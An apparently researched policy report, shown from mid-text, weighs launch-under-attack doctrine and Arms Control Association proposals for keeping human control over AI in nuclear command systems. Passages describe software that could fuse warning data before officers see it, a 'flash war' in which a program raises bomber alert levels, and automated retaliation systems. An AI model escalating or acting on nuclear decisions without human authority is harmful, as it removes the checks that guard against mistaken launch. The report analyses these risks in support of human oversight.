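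If the president waited and the attack was real, the United States would lose many of its silo missiles. The president would then have to retaliate with whatever weapons were left, through a command system that was also under attack.

### The case for keeping the option

Adam Lowther, who proposed the automated launch system in 2019, later defended launch under attack with Derek Williams, an Air Force officer, in the War on the Rocks article *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They stress that no doctrine requires a president to use the option. They argue that it is valuable because a Russian leader planning a first strike cannot know whether his warheads will hit full or empty silos.

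Their most specific argument is about how Russia would attack. If American missiles could not launch quickly, Russia could fire one wave, check the damage by satellite, and fire again at the silos that survived. Because the missiles are on alert, Russia would have to try to destroy them all at once, which takes far more warheads. This is a good argument against making the missiles slow to launch. It is a weaker argument against waiting for a detonation before launching, because once the first wave hit, the surviving missiles could launch before the second.

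Lowther and Williams also doubt that submarines and bombers would be enough. They argue that Russia could hit submarines in port and bombers on the ground with conventional missiles, and that better computing and underwater drones are making submarines harder to hide, though they concede that submarines are survivable once they reach the deep ocean. They see the same trend as Klare and Liang but conclude that it makes launch under attack more necessary for the United States.

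They point out that every known American false alarm is decades old and that another layer of protection always caught the failure. But the layers help only if they fail independently. In June 1980, officers could see that the sensors contradicted the computers. If AI combined the sensor data before anyone saw it, officers might lose that check.

The rules of launch under attack also appear to discourage careful checking. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, quotes the nuclear command expert Bruce Blair, who reported that in the two most frightening false alarms the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert, instead of the three the protocol allowed, and lost their jobs.

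Von Hippel's article appeared in *Arms Control Today* and gives his own views, not the Association's. The next month the journal printed a reply, *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, by Costlow (2024), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy. Costlow argues that an attacker might use thousands of warheads on empty silos and gain nothing. He also lists safeguards that von Hippel left out: other launch centers can send a command that blocks a launch, the missiles have manual locks and safing pins, and the Air Force runs exercises to look for ways around these protections.

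Those safeguards are mainly meant to prevent an unauthorized launch, in which somebody tries to fire a missile without a valid order. But a false warning could lead the president to authorize a launch. The codes would then be correct and the crews would follow their procedures, so the locks would open as designed.

Von Hippel (2024) makes this distinction in *The Author Responds*, writing that he was concerned with "authorized but mistaken launch". His article had contributed to the confusion by claiming that no system existed to deal with "a mistaken or unauthorized launch". Costlow was right to correct the claim about unauthorized launches, but the safeguards in his letter offer little protection if a president believes a false alarm. Von Hippel had suggested one that would still work after a mistaken order, a device to destroy a missile in flight. Test missiles carry such a device, but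 it is left off nuclear-armed missiles because an enemy might obtain the code.

Von Hippel also rejects the deterrence argument for launching on warning. If 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea do not deter an attacker, he writes, the option to launch land-based missiles on warning will not either. He thinks the Pentagon keeps that option to cover every target in its war plans. General George Lee Butler, the first head of Strategic Command, gave a similar explanation in 1998. He said his planners had to guarantee that they could destroy 80% of the enemy's nuclear forces. They could not do so if the president waited out an attack, so they built a process that "powerfully biased" the president toward launching early.

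In its 2022 review, the Biden administration kept the capability to launch under attack but stated that the United States "does not rely on" it for a credible response. This position is closer to von Hippel's view of deterrence than to Costlow's, although it leaves the option available to any president. Von Hippel wants to abolish the land-based missiles. In his 2021 comments, Kimball asked only to delay the replacement missile and keep the existing ones in service for longer.

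### Would de-alerting start a race?

De-alerting means making missiles physically slower to launch, for example by removing a part that takes hours to replace. The main official objection during the Obama administration was that it could make a crisis more dangerous. A government that feared an attack would put its missiles back on alert, and its rival would take this as preparation for a first strike and put its own missiles back on alert. Each would then have a reason to fire first.

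Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”*, replies that the United States would have no reason to put its land-based missiles back on alert, because its submarines already deter an attack. He would also abolish the option to launch on warning, so there would be no reason to have the missiles ready quickly. Wright's argument holds if leaders still believe it when they are frightened. A president who heard that Russia was preparing its missiles might want every weapon ready, whatever the peacetime policy had been.

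The declaration Kimball proposed in 2021 largely avoids this problem. A government could promise not to fire on warning while keeping its missiles on alert, so there would be nothing to re-alert. Because rivals could not verify the promise, a Russian planner would still have to worry that an attack would hit empty silos, which preserves some of the deterrence that Costlow and Lowther value. But the missiles would remain ready to fire within minutes, and a president who believed a false warning could still break the promise.

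## What does the Association want done, and how far have governments gone?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. In his July 2026 speech, Kimball called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient".

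One reason is that governments have not agreed on what "human control" means. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, written for weapons in general, requires a person to select the target and authorize the attack. A person who only supervises and can step in is "on the loop" instead. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that a country might mean either arrangement, and that states have yet to define clearly which actions a person must oversee.

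Even an agreed definition might cover only the last step. According to the Arms Control Association's 2024 brief, the human in the loop also used to check and analyze the warning data and deal with technical faults. A government could hand those jobs to software, leave the president to approve or reject the result, and still claim to have kept its promise.

### What each proposal would prevent

Klare's first full strategy for the Arms Control Association, from December 2020, treated AI as one of several dangerous technologies, along with hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and drone swarms. He wanted to begin with research and unofficial meetings of experts, move on to official talks and voluntary restraint, and end with binding limits. His priorities for those limits included bans on cyber and missile attacks against another country's nuclear command systems. Later lists focus more on what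 a country installs in its own nuclear command systems.

| | December 2020 | November 2024 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Over all weapons and decision-support systems | All nuclear powers should affirm it for nuclear use | Coordinated or binding commitment on nuclear use | The same, ideally binding |
| Barriers to automatic escalation | Voluntary barriers in decision-support software | A person links early warning to launch authority | Physical separation and automated firebreaks | Technical talks on firebreaks |
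| Modernized NC3 | None | Keep old layers of oversight, add no needless software | None | None |
| Limits on decision support | Strict limits for major battlefield decisions | None | No AI selection of nuclear targets | None |
| Openness | Exchanges of information on standards | Testing of common AI standards | Regular reports to an expert body | Regular reports and independent audits |

The main proposal in 2024 was to separate early warning from the systems that authorize a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. An error in the warning software then could not trigger a launch order by itself. In July 2026 Kimball added that the AI should stay physically disconnected from launch authority. The United States already works roughly this way, because officers assess the warning and only the president can order a strike, so the proposal would mainly stop engineers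 from removing an existing barrier. It would do little to stop a person from believing a false warning and acting on it. In June 1980 there were also people between the sensors and the missiles, and Brzezinski still came close to recommending retaliation because of a false warning.

Klare and Liang also want the modernized NC3 to perform the same tasks as the old equipment and keep its several layers of human oversight. They would allow improvements in cybersecurity and reliability but no "extraneous new software functions", because complex systems fail in ways that nobody can predict. They don't say whether "extraneous" covers a new function that might make warnings more reliable, such as software that filters out false missile tracks. Neither of Kimball's 2026 lists repeats this recommendation, although it is the one most relevant to what the Pentagon is now buying.

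Kimball's July list includes a ban on using AI to select targets, whether for nuclear war plans or for "adaptive" targeting after nuclear use has begun. This would address Klare's worry about software that narrows the president's options. The rule would be hard to write because planners also need computers for supporting work, such as calculating flight times, and it would have to define when that work becomes target selection.

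The automated firebreaks in the July speech would cover escalation as well as nuclear use, so they could take effect earlier than the human link. In the "flash war" case, for example, they could prevent a program from raising the alert level of bombers in response to a rival's computer. But firebreaks would add software to NC3, and a faulty one could block a valid order. By September Kimball was asking only for technical talks on firebreaks rather than the commitment he had demanded in July.

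Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in NC3 and what precautions they take. Such reporting would reduce the chance that a rival assumes the worst about a secret system. In September he also called for independent audits to make sure that militaries follow best practices, but he did not specify who would carry them out. Because the certification rules for NC3 are secret, an auditor without a security clearance would have very little to work with.

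The 2024 brief also proposes requiring autonomous weapons to shut down automatically if they lose radio contact with their controllers. This would make a faulty drone less likely to attack a nuclear command post. Militaries would probably resist the rule, since an enemy could disable these weapons by jamming their radios.

Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because a government can change them, so he wants new legislation and international agreements. The AI measures are part of a wider program he proposes, which includes moving away from prompt retaliation and freezing the number of strategic missile launchers and bombers.

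### The Firebreaks project

The Association is trying to fill in the missing details with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, pays for the work. *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network's description of the project, calls existing recommendations on AI and nuclear operations "tentative and scattershot", a criticism that fits some of the Association's own proposals.

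The partners plan to have specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations write a menu of specific measures. They will then test the measures for the United States, partly in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. These exercises could be valuable because a safeguard that looks sensible on paper might confuse officers who have ten minutes to use it. Finally, the partners will ask experts on other nuclear-armed countries whether the same measures would work there. The European Leadership Network will mainly help with this stage.

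The project's description lists no results so far. The Association has continued to discuss the subject elsewhere, including at the September 2026 event where Shanahan spoke. The Association's announcement, *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), did not present the event as part of the project. Two months later its journal, Arms Control Today, ran two features on the subject, one with nearly the same title as the event. The other, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards", which is also the aim of Firebreaks.

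### What governments have promised

Governments' promises differ in how much of a nuclear decision they cover. The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in 2022, committing to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording covers the early steps that worry Klare, such as missile warning, because they inform the decision. The Trump administration kept the substance of the commitment in its May 2026 report for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty review, promising a human in the loop "in all cases".

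The best-known promise came on November 16, 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement matters because two rivals made it jointly, but it covers only the decision itself and not the information leaders would base it on.

Congress used different wording again in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions must still take "positive human actions", even with AI in use. This requirement applies only after the president has decided. A program whose output convinced the president that an attack was under way would violate neither this policy nor the Biden-Xi statement, as long as people gave and carried out any order to use nuclear weapons.

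Russia told the 2026 treaty review that people have a "decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association records that in December 2024 Russia opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it. Kimball called for prohibitions that ensure "meaningful human control" in his July speech, so Russia's objection would apply to a treaty that used his wording.

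The UN General Assembly came closest to the Association's position in resolution 80/23, adopted on December 1, 2025. The resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm human control over NC3 containing AI and put that control into practice. It also urges them to state that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Kimball's reporting proposal builds on this idea. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and the 2026 treaty review ended without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so.

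Governments have also weakened some promises. The State Department's original 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI included the sentence about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but Kimball notes that the current published text omits it.

Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that there had been "modest progress" toward agreement on human control. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, a November 2026 paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a computer that launches weapons on its own. But they have not formally committed to renouncing one.

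### Trump and Xi in the autumn of 2026

In his September editorial, Kimball urged Trump and Xi to use their meeting in Washington that month to open high-level talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear systems. Shanahan also hoped they would begin turning the Biden-Xi principle into concrete measures. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Both could help officials clear up a dangerous misunderstanding, but they don't limit what a military may install in its NC3. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi pressed for AI safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

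Trump and Xi came closer to the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that both leaders wanted a human involved in all major military operations and that AI should not be autonomous in them. A nuclear strike would clearly be a major military operation, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

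Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but setting no date. Kimball welcomed their statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, but told Renshaw and Hunnicutt, "We need much more than rhetoric" (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

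### Who could check?

Even a binding commitment would be hard to verify. Kimball argues that countries could monitor a freeze on launchers from a distance, because satellites can see silos. But satellite images would not show whether a person or a program assessed a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have "no means of verification of human control". On-site inspection would not solve the problem, because inspectors could learn the system's vulnerabilities, and its owner could change the code after they left.

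Klare acknowledged in the December 2020 strategy that governments cannot count and monitor AI as they do missiles. He took a partial answer from the nuclear scholar James Acton, who argued that a pledge not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would be "enforceable" even without traditional verification, because each country could detect an intrusion and retaliate. But this works only for actions against another country's system. If a country removes a human check from its own warning system, its rivals have no intrusion to detect.

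Some of the proposals need verification much less than others. Keeping a human between warning and launch protects a country from errors in its own software, so it is worth doing even if every rival cheats. The ban on AI target selection is harder to sustain, because a military that believes AI would improve its targeting would expect to lose an advantage by complying alone. Governments could lie in regular reports, but officials would at least have to answer questions about them.

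Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements on military AI in general. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete as quickly as the pace of AI research suggests. Much of the technology is also commercial, so some standards and testing practices are already public, and governments could refer to them without exposing secret programs. Using these standards would make an agreement easier to write, but it would not help Washington find out what software a Chinese command center was running.

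### Could automation make threats more effective?

A government might also see an advantage in taking people out of the decision. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is often unconvincing, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The threat becomes easier to believe if a computer will carry it out whatever the leader later decides.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment that tested this idea on British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they come to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

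Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger, not as a reason to build such a system. The result concerns an aggressor trying to keep others out of a war, not a country deterring an attack on itself. A survey also cannot measure the chance that the machine would fire by mistake. And a real Russian government would have to convince NATO that the automation existed. NATO could easily dismiss the threat as a bluff, because of the same secrecy that makes a promise of human control hard to check. Still, if leaders expect automation to work as it did in the experiment, they have a reason to refuse the commitment Kimball wants, or to break it.

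The defensive argument for automation is better, and it partly serves the Association's own aims. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that the Soviet Perimeter system would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, give launch authority to a lower-level official. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to fire on warning, because they expect retaliation even if they die. But the official would have to decide whether to fire, and might know little beyond what the machine reported. Such a system would still have a human in the loop, so it might satisfy the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on.
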